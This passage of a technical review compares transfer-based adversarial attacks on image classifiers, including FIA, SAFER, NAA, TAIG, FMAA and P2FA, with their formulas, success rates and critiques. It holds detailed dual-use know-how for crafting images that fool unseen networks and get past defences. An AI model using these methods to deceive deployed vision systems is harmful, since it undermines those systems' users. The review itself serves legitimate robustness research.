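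Using several patch sizes seems to help. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source model, Zhang and colleagues started with one-pixel patches and added the larger sizes one by one. The full set of four sizes gave the highest success rate. *SMP-Attack* (Yang, Liu and Ming, 2025) goes further by using irregular patches that follow the colours of the image.

The best size depends on what the mask is for. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks* (2023) applies masks during the attack steps instead of using them to compute weights. Dropping single pixels in those steps made transfer worse, and success improved with patch size up to a point, so the method uses patches 32 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues recommend staying below 10 pixels to preserve the content of the image. Single-pixel masks work well for computing weights in FIA, so their failure during the attack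 steps probably doesn't carry over to that use.

*Improving Feature-Level Adversarial Transferability via Diversity Attribution* combines several alterations, splitting the image into blocks and applying pixel dropping, patch masking, Gaussian noise and random changes to the frequency spectrum. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source model, attacks using this mixture fooled five other normally trained networks 90.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 84.1 percent for Random Patch and 82.2 percent for FIA. The mixture also did better than any one of the four alterations applied to the whole image. Against normally trained models, the noise worked best at a standard deviation of 48 grey levels, near the top of the range that worked well for SmoothGrad.

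The same work measures how closely the weights of different networks agree, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Between pairs of four networks, the similarity was only 0.08 to 0.10 for Random Patch's aggregate gradients and 0.08 to 0.12 for the mixture's. The small increase fits the idea that varied damage filters out some model-specific information. But the similarity was measured at the output layer, where the networks have the same number of values, not at the middle layers that the attacks weight. The work also doesn't report the similarity for raw gradients, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the averaging itself.

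### SAFER: mixing blocks and frequencies

Luo and colleagues object that masks mostly disturb the recognisable content of a picture, while convolutional networks rely heavily on fine texture and edges. Their attack, SAFER (Semantic and Abstract FEatures disRuption), alters both.

In a preliminary test, the weights were computed from copies with random noise added only to their fine detail. This improved transfer from Inception-v3 to seven other models, and widening the range of detail that the noise covered improved it further.

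To separate coarse from fine, SAFER uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. The result, called the frequency spectrum, is a grid of the same size as the picture, in which each number gives the strength of one pattern. The broadest patterns are in the top left corner and the finest in the bottom right. SAFER's first operation, Self-Mix, adds a rotated version of the spectrum to the original and converts the sum back into a picture:

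Self-Mix(x) = D⁻¹[D(x) + s × R(D(x), β)]

D is the transform, D⁻¹ is its inverse and R rotates the spectrum about its centre by an angle β. Luo and colleagues choose β at random between −45 and 45 degrees for each copy and set the mixing strength s to 0.4.

The original spectrum dominates the sum, so the picture remains recognisable. Broad patterns in a photograph are usually far stronger than fine ones, so the operation changes the fine ones proportionally more. Suppose a broad pattern has a strength of 900 and a fine one has a strength of 5, and the rotation brings values of 20 and 50 to their positions. The strength of the broad pattern rises to 900 + 0.4 × 20 = 908, an increase of less than 1 percent, while that of the fine one rises to 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 25, five times its original value.

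Self-Mix therefore leaves the coarse content almost untouched, and a second operation, BlockMix, compensates for this. It divides the image into 5 × 5 blocks and replaces some of them with the corresponding blocks of z, a picture of another class:

BlockMix(x, z) at block (i, j) = x(i, j) with probability q, and z(i, j) otherwise

The keep probability q is 0.9, so on average two or three of the 25 blocks in a copy come from the other picture. SAFER applies BlockMix first, then Self-Mix, and averages the gradients over 30 such copies:

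w = (1/C) Σₙ ∂S/∂A, computed at the image Self-Mix(BlockMix(x, zₙ))

The weighted loss and the attack steps come from FIA. The published algorithm is written with the gradient of the loss J, where FIA uses the gradient of the logit S. If J is the cross-entropy loss, this would reverse the direction of the weights, and the attack would make the true class more likely. Since the attack works, the notation is probably a mistake.

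### SAFER's results

Luo and colleagues tested the attacks on five normally trained convolutional networks, three with ensemble adversarial training, and five vision transformers. This table averages their success rates over the seven convolutional networks other than the source and over the five transformers:

| Source | CNNs: FIA | CNNs: Random Patch | CNNs: SAFER | Transformers: FIA | Transformers: Random Patch | Transformers: SAFER |
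|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 59.7 | 62.2 | 66.2 | 42.2 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Inception-v4 | 54.1 | 58.1 | 64.9 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 41.9 | 49.2 | 55.9 |
| VGG-16 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 69.9 | 79.8 | 83.4 |

SAFER has the highest average in every row. With Inception-v3 as the source, it raised FIA's success rate on Inception-v4 from 83.3 to 87.2 percent and on the hardest adversarially trained model from 23.5 to 31.5 percent. Among the transformers, it raised the rate on DeiT-B from 34.6 to 43.8 percent and on Swin-T from 50.9 to 59.0 percent. With VGG-16 as the source, the convolutional targets leave almost no room for improvement, but the average on transformers rose by 13.5 points. Random Patch accounts for 10 of those points, so most of the gain does not require SAFER's frequency mixing.

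SAFER is based on the observation that convolutional networks depend on fine texture, yet for three of the four sources its advantage over FIA is at least as large on transformers as on convolutional networks. This result and the success of the mixture of four alterations both suggest that the variety of the copies may matter more than which frequencies they disturb.

SAFER's results are uneven against defences that clean the image before classifying it. With Inception-v3 as the source model, it improved on FIA from 68.0 to 76.4 percent against JPEG compression and from 10.5 to 24.1 percent against HGD, a trained denoiser. Against NRP, a network trained to purify images, it reached only 6.8 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for FIA.

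If anything, the settings favour the older attacks. Luo and colleagues gave FIA and Random Patch weaker masks against adversarially trained models and transformers, as the earlier papers recommend. This assumes that the attacker knows the target's model type, but a transfer attack is supposed to work without that knowledge. SAFER uses the same settings for all targets. Its mixing strength of 0.4 is a compromise, because stronger mixing works better against normally trained models but not against adversarially trained ones. Success peaks when the attacker keeps 80 to 90 percent of the blocks and replaces the rest.

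### SAFER's ablation and its baseline

Luo and colleagues also tested BlockMix and Self-Mix separately, with Inception-v3 as the source. The first and last rows of this table come from their main comparison and the others from the ablation:

| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 42.4 | 33.0 | 39.6 | 15.4 |
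| Neither operation | 100.0 | 41.8 | 32.6 | 38.9 | 14.8 |
| BlockMix only | 96.2 | 69.7 | 59.5 | 61.6 | 32.6 |
| Self-Mix only | 96.0 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 47.9 |
| Both | 98.5 | 86.5 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 52.5 |
| FIA | 98.3 | 83.3 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 43.3 |

BlockMix and Self-Mix work better together than separately, and Self-Mix contributes more. On the normally trained targets, BlockMix alone does much worse than FIA's simple pixel dropping, and Self-Mix alone does slightly worse. Self-Mix does better than pixel dropping on the adversarially trained model. Luo and colleagues write that BlockMix and Self-Mix raise transferability by 16.3 and 32.6 percent, but their ablation shows average gains of 21.5 and 33.8 points across the seven other models.

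The row with neither operation is a problematic baseline. If an attacker ran SAFER without altering the copies, all 30 gradients would be identical and their scaled sum would be the raw gradient, so the proper baseline is the weighted loss with raw-gradient weights. But the row's figures match plain MI-FGSM to within a point, including the 100 percent success on the source model, and Luo and colleagues describe the gains as improvements over MI-FGSM.

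The rise from 41.8 to 86.5 percent on Inception-v4 thus combines the effects of moving the attack to a middle layer, weighting that layer's features and refining the weights. The comparison with FIA is more informative because both attacks use the same loss, layer and number of copies. In that comparison, SAFER's alterations outperform random pixel dropping by about 3 to 4 points on Inception-v4. The 2021 ablation by Wang, Guo and colleagues remains the more direct test of how much averaging improves on raw gradients.

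## What is gained by integrating gradients along a path?

An attacker can average gradients over a series of images that leads from a black picture to the real photograph, instead of damaging the photograph at random. Researchers first developed this idea to explain networks even when saturation leaves an important feature with a gradient close to zero.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

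f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Suppose x is the strength of a beak feature. The score of 0 is wrong as an explanation but partly right for an attacker, because weakening the feature from 2 to 1.5 doesn't change the output. Weakening it to 0.5 halves the output, so an attacker should care about a saturated feature only if the perturbation budget allows a change large enough to leave the flat region.

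### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues compute the gradient at every point on a straight line from a baseline image b, usually black, to the real image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative computed at b + α(x − b)

S is the class score and i is a pixel value. As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture brightens from black to the full photograph. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is the total change in the pixel value.

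In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. At four evenly spaced points (0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75), the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's total change of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the output rose.

The integrated gradients of all pixel values add up to S(x) − S(b), because adding up the slope along a path gives the total rise. This property is called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 images along the path replaces the integral.

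Completeness does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For example, a function might output the smaller of two inputs, which go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line, the first input is always the smaller one, so it receives all the credit. If the path raises the first input to 1 and then raises the second to 3, the output changes only while the second input rises, so the second input receives all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several other sets of axioms also single out the straight line, but that each result fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

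Integration also reduces saturation without removing it. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) split the path for Inception-v3 into a part where the output was still rising and a part where it had levelled off. The scores from the flat part were noisier, and the full result was closer to them than to the scores from the rising part. In an example from *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), the gradients just 2 percent of the way along the path alone gave an excellent explanation. With 30 equal steps, the first sample is at 3.3 percent, so the method can miss such a region.

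### Conductance: scores for inner features

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to features inside the network. The chain rule splits each pixel's gradient into contributions that pass through the separate features of a layer. The conductance of feature f collects everything that passes through it:

C_f = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂A_f) × (∂A_f/∂xᵢ) dα

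Suppose a pixel value goes from 0 to 1, a feature equals twice the pixel value, and the function f above turns the feature into the output. The slope of the output with respect to the feature is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, and the slope of the feature with respect to the pixel is 2 throughout. The feature's conductance is 0.5 × 2 = 1, while the raw gradient at the end of the path is 0. In any layer, the conductances of all the features add up to S(x) − S(b).

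Dhamdhere and colleagues compare conductance with internal influence, a simpler score that averages ∂S/∂A_f along the path. They object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. If a feature equals minus the pixel value and the output equals the feature, raising the pixel from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1. Conductance gives the feature a score of −1, but internal influence gives it +1.

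For an attack, however, +1 is the more useful value, because lowering this feature further lowers the output. An attacker needs to know whether to raise or lower the feature, but conductance measures what the feature has contributed so far.

Internal influence also did worse than conductance in tests on real images. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time from a GoogLeNet and compared the fall in the class score with each filter's importance. Over 100 ImageNet images, the correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for internal influence. It was 0.92 for gradient times activation, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing single filters artificially favours that method. Removing the filters with the highest conductance changed the network's answer after 3.7 filters on average, while removing the ten with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the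 100 images.

### NAA and its shortcut

The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA), which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, introduced, starts from conductance. With a black baseline and n images along the path, the exact score of a feature is approximately

C_f ≈ (1/n) Σₘ gₘ × hₘ

Here gₘ is the derivative of the output with respect to the feature at the mth image. The other factor, hₘ, is the sum over all pixels of the pixel value times the derivative of the feature with respect to that pixel.

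One backward pass gives gₘ for every feature in the layer, but computing hₘ this way takes a separate pass for each feature. Zhang and colleagues put the cost at nearly a million gradient computations per image on the path. To avoid it, they assume that gₘ and hₘ have zero covariance, meaning that one is not systematically high or low when the other is high. The average of the products then equals the product of the averages:

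C_f ≈ w_f × (A_f − B_f)

The weight w_f is the average of gₘ, which is the internal influence of the feature. B_f is the feature's activation for the black image. The difference A_f − B_f is the average of hₘ, because adding up the feature's slope along the path gives its total change.

Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that gₘ depends on the layers after the feature and hₘ on the layers before it, and that these are independent parts of the network. But both parts process the same brightening picture. If the early layers change most while the goose is becoming visible, and the output is also most sensitive then, gₘ and hₘ will be high together. For example, suppose a feature rises by 2, 1, 1 and 0 in four steps, and the output's slopes are 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The exact score is 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 = 2.3, but the shortcut multiplies the total rise by the average slope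 and gives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Zhang and colleagues don't test the assumption directly by comparing the two scores on a real network.

The assumption was not needed to save computation either. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, had already shown that conductance can be written as

C_f ≈ Σₘ gₘ × (the change in feature f from image m − 1 to image m)

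This sum gave the 2.3 above. The changes come from ordinary forward passes, so the calculation needs only one backward pass per image.

More exact scores do not always work better in practice, though. When Shrikumar and colleagues removed features from a small network for handwritten digits, conductance predicted the effect no better than the raw gradient times A_f − B_f. The average errors were 457.9 and 457.3 in the first convolutional layer, and 255.5 and 255.3 in the second. They warn that the two methods may differ more elsewhere, because the raw gradient is prone to saturation.

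### What separates NAA from FIA

To attack, NAA replaces A_f with A′_f, the activation for the altered image, and minimises a combination of the resulting scores:

L = Σ p(C_f) over features with C_f ≥ 0 − γ × Σ q(−C_f) over features with C_f < 0, where C_f = w_f × (A′_f − B_f)

The functions p and q can emphasise large or small scores, and γ sets how much the negative ones count. Zhang and colleagues obtained their best results with γ = 1 and with p and q leaving the scores unchanged. The loss then reduces to

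L = Σ w_f × A′_f − Σ w_f × B_f

NAA computes the weights once, before the attack begins, and the black image's activations never change. The second sum is therefore constant and does not affect the gradient that the attack follows. The first sum is the weighted loss of FIA, the attack by Wang, Guo and colleagues. FIA also scales its weights to unit length, but this makes no difference with MI-FGSM. If both attacks take the gradient of the logit (Zhang and colleagues say only "output"), the only remaining difference is that NAA averages this gradient over darkened copies of the image and FIA over masked ones.

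Even this difference may be smaller in practice. Zhang and colleagues write that they follow SmoothGrad when they compute the average, so their copies may also contain random noise, although the published algorithm has none. Their code is adapted from FIA's and uses the same number of copies, 30.

This largely undermines the claim that NAA works because it attributes the output to features more accurately. Its weights are internal influences, which did worse than conductance in Dhamdhere and colleagues' tests. More exact scores would not necessarily help either. By completeness, a layer's exact scores add up to S(x) − S(b). An attacker who recomputed them at every step and minimised their sum would therefore be minimising the logit, which is an ordinary attack on the output and overfits as such attacks do. NAA differs from that attack only because its weights are fixed and approximate.

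Zhang and colleagues suggest that treating the early and late layers as independent helps adversarial images transfer, because an attack that relied on the connection between the layers would overfit to the source model. They support this by showing that images made on Inception-v3 transfer well to Inception-v4, but they describe this as only a partial check.

Using darkened copies of the photograph may avoid saturation. Zhang and colleagues say that FIA suffers from saturation because it uses the gradient at the original input, but FIA uses masked copies. With a drop rate of 0.3, the average of those copies is the photograph at 70 percent brightness, so they too lie partway toward black. NAA's copies cover the whole range from black to the original, including very dark pictures in which the output is still rising.

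### NAA's results against FIA

Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks in 2022 on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, with a budget of 16 and ten steps. The table averages their success rates, in percent, over the three normally trained models other than the source and over five adversarially trained ones:

| Source | Normal targets: FIA | Normal targets: NAA | Adversarially trained: FIA | Adversarially trained: NAA |
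|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 39.4 | 51.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 37.4 | 47.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 59.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.0 | 84.8 | 47.9 | 60.7 |

NAA leads FIA by an average of about 3 points on normally trained models and almost 11 on adversarially trained ones. When Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) reran both attacks in *DANAA*, the lead on adversarially trained models averaged about 7 points. With Inception-v3 as the source, it fell from 12.0 to 5.6, mainly because FIA did better than before. A different drop rate could explain FIA's improvement, since FIA needs a lower rate against adversarially trained models.

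Zhang and colleagues also combined each attack with an older one, PIDIM, and tested the images generated on Inception-v3 against seven other defences. NAA had an average success rate of 57.9 percent, compared with 52.0 percent for FIA. NAA led by 6 to 12 points against defences that resize, compress or otherwise clean the image. Its lead was 2 points or less against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and against two models with stronger forms of adversarial training.

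### Steps, signs and sizes

Zhang and colleagues found that attacks using Inception-v3 as the source model succeeded more often as the number of images on the path increased. They chose 30 images to balance success against computation.

Adding steps helps differently from adding random masks, because the darkened copies are always the same and extra ones only make the integral more precise. *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (2024) measured the gradients with respect to the pixels at ten points along a straight path and found that neighbouring gradients were very similar. It concludes that summing them does little to reduce overfitting to the source model. If NAA's copies do contain SmoothGrad's noise, some of the benefit of extra steps may come from averaging that noise.

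To test how much signs matter, Zhang and colleagues varied γ, the weight of negative scores relative to positive ones. The attack succeeded most often at γ = 1, when both counted equally, and less often at higher or lower values. So strengthening the evidence against a class helps an attack as much as weakening the evidence for it.

To test whether the size of a score matters, Zhang and colleagues tried five functions for p and q: logarithm, square root, linear, square and exponential. The logarithm and square root bring large and small scores closer together, while the square and exponential give more weight to the large ones. The linear pair did best against both normally and adversarially trained models. They conclude that scores of different sizes are equally important, but a linear function still makes a feature with twice the score count twice as much, so the result means that distorting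 these proportions doesn't help.

Both findings fit the derivation of the weighted loss, in which the plain sum estimates the change in the logit. They also bear on the attribution claim. When γ is 1 and the functions are linear, the black image's activations contribute only a constant, so they cannot influence the attack. Every setting that Zhang and colleagues tried with a different γ or nonlinear functions did worse.

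### DANAA: a curved path

Double Adversarial Neuron Attribution (DANAA), the attack that Jin and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the straight line with a path that the network's own gradient helps to shape. It starts at the clean photograph instead of a black image, and each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + r × sign(gradient at xₜ) + noise}

The step size r is 0.0025, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25. The attack sums the feature gradients along this path and uses the total as weights. It then perturbs the clean photograph in the usual way. Jin and colleagues adopt NAA's zero-covariance assumption without testing it, so the result is again a weighted sum of features, with the weights computed from a different set of copies of the photograph.

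Research on explaining networks offers some support for a curved path. *IG2* (2024) also uses gradients to build its path, and shows that such a path can leave the saturated region sooner than a straight line. In a toy example, the curved path gave a positive score to an important input that ordinary integrated gradients had scored 0.

But DANAA's noise has a standard deviation 100 times the size of its gradient step, so its path is largely a random walk. Jin and colleagues tried noise levels from 0.2 to 0.4 and step sizes from 0.00025 to 0.25, but they didn't test a version without noise or one without the gradient. So we can't tell from their experiments whether the curve improves the weights or whether DANAA mostly works like SmoothGrad. Stronger noise generally helped against normally trained targets, and weaker noise helped against adversarially trained ones.

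DANAA beat NAA in tests by Jin and colleagues, with 86.8 percent of its attacks transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, compared with 83.0 percent for NAA. Jin and colleagues report an average gain of 7.1 percent on adversarially trained models, though their individual results suggest a figure closer to 6 points. The gap was wider in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, where DANAA averaged more than 55 percent and NAA about 40.

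### TAIG: integrated gradients on pixels

Huang and Kong applied integrated gradients to the pixels in 2022, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (TAIG). Their attack has no attacked layer and no feature weights. At every step it recomputes the integrated gradients of the true class's logit and moves each pixel value against their sign:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(IG(xₜ))

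Here α is the step size. Pixel values are never negative, so with a black baseline the factor in front of the integral doesn't affect the sign. The straight-line version, TAIG-S, therefore follows the sum of the gradients over darkened copies, as Huang and Kong point out. The other version, TAIG-R, adds random noise, up to the perturbation budget, to each point on the path and connects the points with short straight segments. Completeness still holds because it holds for every segment.

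On ResNet-50, the TAIG-S direction had the same sign as the plain gradient for 68 percent of pixel values, and the TAIG-R direction did for 58 percent. Chance would give about 50 percent. Huang and Kong do not regard the limited agreement as a fault, since closer agreement would only make the attack stronger on the source model.

TAIG-R agreed less with the source model's gradient than TAIG-S did, but it transferred better. In 2022, with ResNet-50 as the source and a perturbation limit of about 13 grey levels, TAIG-R fooled five other networks 79.8 percent of the time on average and TAIG-S 52.1 percent. An older attack that averages gradients over five darkened copies reached 44.8 percent. TAIG-S, which uses 30 darkened copies and a formal integral, gained about 7 percentage points over the older attack, and TAIG-R's noisy path added another 28.

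DIM, the attack that randomly resizes the image, averaged 42.5 percent with the plain gradient, 66.4 percent with TAIG-S and 85.9 percent with TAIG-R. To achieve these gains, TAIG computes 1,500 gradients per image (30 at each of 50 steps), whereas NAA needs 40 (30 for its weights and ten for its steps).

Later pixel-level attacks have also gained from more varied paths. MuMoDIG, the attack in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, transforms the images so that the gradients along its paths differ more. It also discards paths on which pixel values do not move steadily in one direction. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, it averaged 65.2 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for an earlier attack that combines ordinary integrated gradients with momentum.

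## Should the weights change while the attack runs?

FIA and NAA compute their weights from altered copies of the clean image before the attack begins, and keep them for every step. By the last step, the image and its features have changed, so the weights may no longer reflect which features matter. Several later attacks therefore recompute the gradients during the attack. This may make the attack depend more on the source model, which the weighted loss is supposed to prevent.

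### How fixed weights go stale

A weight is a slope, and slopes change when ReLUs in the later layers switch on or off. Suppose the goose logit depends on a beak feature b and a neck feature n:

S = 2 × ReLU(b − 3) + n

At b = 4 and n = 3, S is 5 and the weights are 2 and 1. Suppose a small pixel change lowers b by 0.1 and raises n by 0.1. The weighted loss changes by −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the attack keeps repeating the change. After ten repetitions, b is 3, n is 4 and S has fallen to 4. The ReLU then switches off, and the correct weights become 0 and 1. Every further repetition raises S by 0.1, but the attack continues because the loss computed with the fixed weights still falls by 0.1. After twenty repetitions, S is back at 5.

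He and colleagues designed the Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack (FMAA) to solve this problem. They support their argument with success rates but don't measure how much the correct weights change over ten steps. The change may be smaller than the example suggests, because FIA averages its weights over masked copies of the image, and the masks alter the image far more than the attack can. This averaging should make the weights less sensitive to a single ReLU.

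### How new gradients can bring overfitting back

When a feature-level attack uses raw gradients as weights, its first step is the same as that of an ordinary attack on the logit. If the attacker recomputes the raw gradients at every step, then every step matches the ordinary attack, and the feature-level attack overfits in the same way.

In *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) write the gradient of MI-FGSM as a weighted sum over features, with weights that change at every step. They state that these weights depend increasingly on the source model, and give this as the reason for keeping the weights fixed. They don't measure this dependence, but it fits the known behaviour of I-FGSM, whose adversarial images transfer less well as the number of steps grows.

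An attacker can update the weights during the attack without turning it into an attack on the output by computing them from masked copies of the current image. The features' response to the pixels still comes from the unmasked image, so the two no longer combine into the gradient of the logit. The difference between the two attacks shrinks as the masks remove less of the image.

### FMAA: weights with a memory

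FMAA updates the weights at every step but keeps a running total of the earlier ones, as MI-FGSM does for pixel gradients. Each step has three parts:

1. Mask the current image at random 30 times and average the gradients at the attacked layer, as FIA does for the clean image. Call the average Gₜ.
2. Scale Gₜ so that the absolute values of its entries sum to 1, and add it to the old weights: wₜ₊₁ = λ · wₜ + Gₜ / ‖Gₜ‖₁, starting from w₀ = 0.
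3. Take one MI-FGSM step that lowers the weighted loss Σ wₜ₊₁ × A′.

The published algorithm has the same notation slip as SAFER's. The gradient of the training loss appears where the gradient of the logit should be.

The factor λ sets how much the old weights count. He and colleagues use 1.1, and since this is above 1, the oldest gradients count most. At the tenth step, the gradient from the clean image has been multiplied by 1.1 nine times, so it has a coefficient of 2.36, while the newest has a coefficient of 1. The coefficients of all ten gradients add up to 15.94. The same calculation for other values of λ gives these shares:

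| λ | Share of the clean image's gradient at step 10 | Share of the newest gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 15% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 34% | 1% |
| 4.0 | 75% | almost 0% |

At λ = 0 the attack uses only the newest gradients, and at λ = 4 it is close to FIA with fixed weights. He and colleagues tested values from 0 to 4 with Inception-v3 as the source and four other networks as targets. On all four targets, success rose with λ, peaked between 1.0 and 1.5, and then fell. A mixture therefore worked better than either extreme, as one would expect if fixed weights become outdated and new ones overfit.

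The masks complicate this reading because FMAA drops 40 percent of the pixels at the first step and 10 percent at later ones. A large λ also means relying on heavily masked copies, and 40 percent is above the best rate for FIA's fixed weights. He and colleagues found that starting with heavy masking and then switching to light masking worked well. They suggest that the first masks affect all later steps, which makes sense given how long the memory lasts.

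In their 2022 results, FMAA beat FIA with every source model. The table averages the success rates, in percent, over eight normally trained targets and five adversarially trained ones:

| Source | Normal targets: FIA | Normal targets: FMAA | Adversarially trained: FIA | Adversarially trained: FMAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 46.6 | 53.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 74.1 | 84.3 | 48.0 | 66.8 |
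| ResNet-152 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| VGG-16 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

FMAA also fooled the source model more often, with success rising from 89.1 to 97.0 percent on Inception-ResNet-v2. The updated weights therefore fit the attack more closely to the source, yet transfer still improved. But with Inception-v3 as the source, the gain against the hardest adversarially trained model was less than 2 percentage points.

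When two VGGs and two ResNets served together as the source, FIA did worse against adversarially trained models than DIM, which attacks the output and randomly resizes the image. FIA averaged 89.3 percent, DIM 92.3 and FMAA 95.9. Using several sources already filters out some of what is specific to each, so fixed feature weights may help less.

FMAA needs much more computation than FIA: it computes 300 gradients for its weights, while FIA computes 30, and each attack computes ten more for its steps. Giving FIA more masked copies of the clean image would probably not close the gap in success rate, because its success levels off at about 30 copies. The comparison would be fairer, though, if FIA ran more attack steps. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which runs both attacks from ResNet-50, FMAA still leads by an average of 10 points.

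### BFA: weights from the attack's own path

*Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA). According to Wang, Ge and colleagues, BFA computes its weights from the intermediate images of an iterative gradient attack. The aim is to suppress "white-box" features, which are specific to the source model, and strengthen "black-box" features, which other networks share. BFA also changes FIA's loss so that it distinguishes positive from negative factors.

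Half-finished adversarial images could help to tell the two kinds of feature apart if an iterative attack overfits, because much of its early damage would then fall on features that only the source model uses. Those features would already be disrupted in later images, so the gradients there may depend more on the features that are left. Zhu and colleagues assume the opposite, that gradients from later images are more specific to the source model. Comparing weights from early and late images across several networks would show which view is right.

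DANAA also collects gradients along a path, but a mostly random one, whereas BFA's path is that of an actual attack.

It is less clear why separating positive and negative weights should help. FIA's loss already treats them in opposite ways, so the split matters only if one group counts more than the other or the two go through different functions. In NAA's experiments with both options, treating the groups equally worked best, but NAA's weights came from darkened images, and BFA's may behave differently.

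BFA has the highest average of the feature-level attacks in the 2026 benchmark, at 71.6 percent, compared with 38.6 percent for FIA. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute its lead to separating positive and negative factors. But their benchmark compares only complete attacks, so the lead could equally come from the intermediate images.

### P2FA and the one-step argument

Liu, Wu and colleagues make a more general criticism of fixed weights in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* (ICML 2025). They argue that existing feature-level attacks take multiple steps in pixel space but are essentially equivalent to a single step in feature space in the direction of the importance weights.

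The premise is easy to derive. With fixed weights, the weighted loss L = Σ_f w_f × A′_f is linear in the features, so

∂L/∂A′_f = w_f

The right-hand side contains neither the current features nor the step number, so the gradient in feature space is the same at every step. Suppose the attacker could change the features directly, in T steps of size η. The result would be

A_T = A₀ − T × η × w

With fixed weights of 0.75 for the beak and −0.5 for the plumage, ten steps of size 0.1 lower the beak feature by 0.75 and raise the plumage feature by 0.5, as does one step of size 1. Momentum doesn't change the direction, because it only adds multiples of the same vector.

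By contrast, for an attack on the logit, the gradient in feature space is ∂S/∂A at the current features, which changes whenever a ReLU in a later layer switches on or off.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The attacker can change the features only by changing the pixels, so the gradient depends on how the features respond to each pixel as well as on the weights. This response changes from step to step because the layers before the attacked one also contain ReLUs. Suppose the weight is fixed and the beak feature starts at 4. Brightening a pixel lowers the feature by 0.2 per grey level for the first 5 levels, then raises it by 0.3 per level. A single step of 16 levels takes the feature to 4 − 1 + 3.3 = 6.3, which helps the true class. Ten steps of 1.6 levels, with the gradient recomputed each time, lower it to 3.04 after three steps and then keep it between 3.04 and 3.42.

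The weight vector w gives the intended direction for the features, but they don't follow it, because the attack can move them only in directions that small pixel changes can produce.

The argument therefore establishes a narrower claim than its wording suggests. A fixed-weight attack recomputes the gradient through the layers before the attacked one at every step, but it computes the gradient through the later layers only once and then treats those layers as linear. This is He and colleagues' objection stated geometrically. The objection doesn't apply to every earlier feature-level attack, because FMAA's weights change at each step and the derivative of NRDM's distance loss depends on the current features.

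In a summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues blame the inefficiency on modifying pixels. The derivation suggests that the constant weights are the cause instead, because an attack that modifies pixels but updates its weights doesn't have a constant gradient in feature space.

### Perturbing features, then finding the pixels

P2FA first perturbs the features several times, guided by their importance, and then "inverts" the result by looking for pixels that produce the perturbed features.

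By the paper's own argument, repeated perturbations can help only if the importance weights change between them, because steps with fixed weights add up to one longer step. In the beak and neck example, four steps of size 0.25 with fixed weights of 2 and 1 lower the beak feature from 4 to 2 and the neck feature from 3 to 2, which leaves a logit of 2. If the attacker recomputes the weights after each step, the beak feature stops at 3, where its weight becomes 0, while the neck feature still falls to 2. The logit is again 2, but the beak feature has changed half as much. This matters later because the attacker must produce all the feature changes by altering pixels within the same budget.

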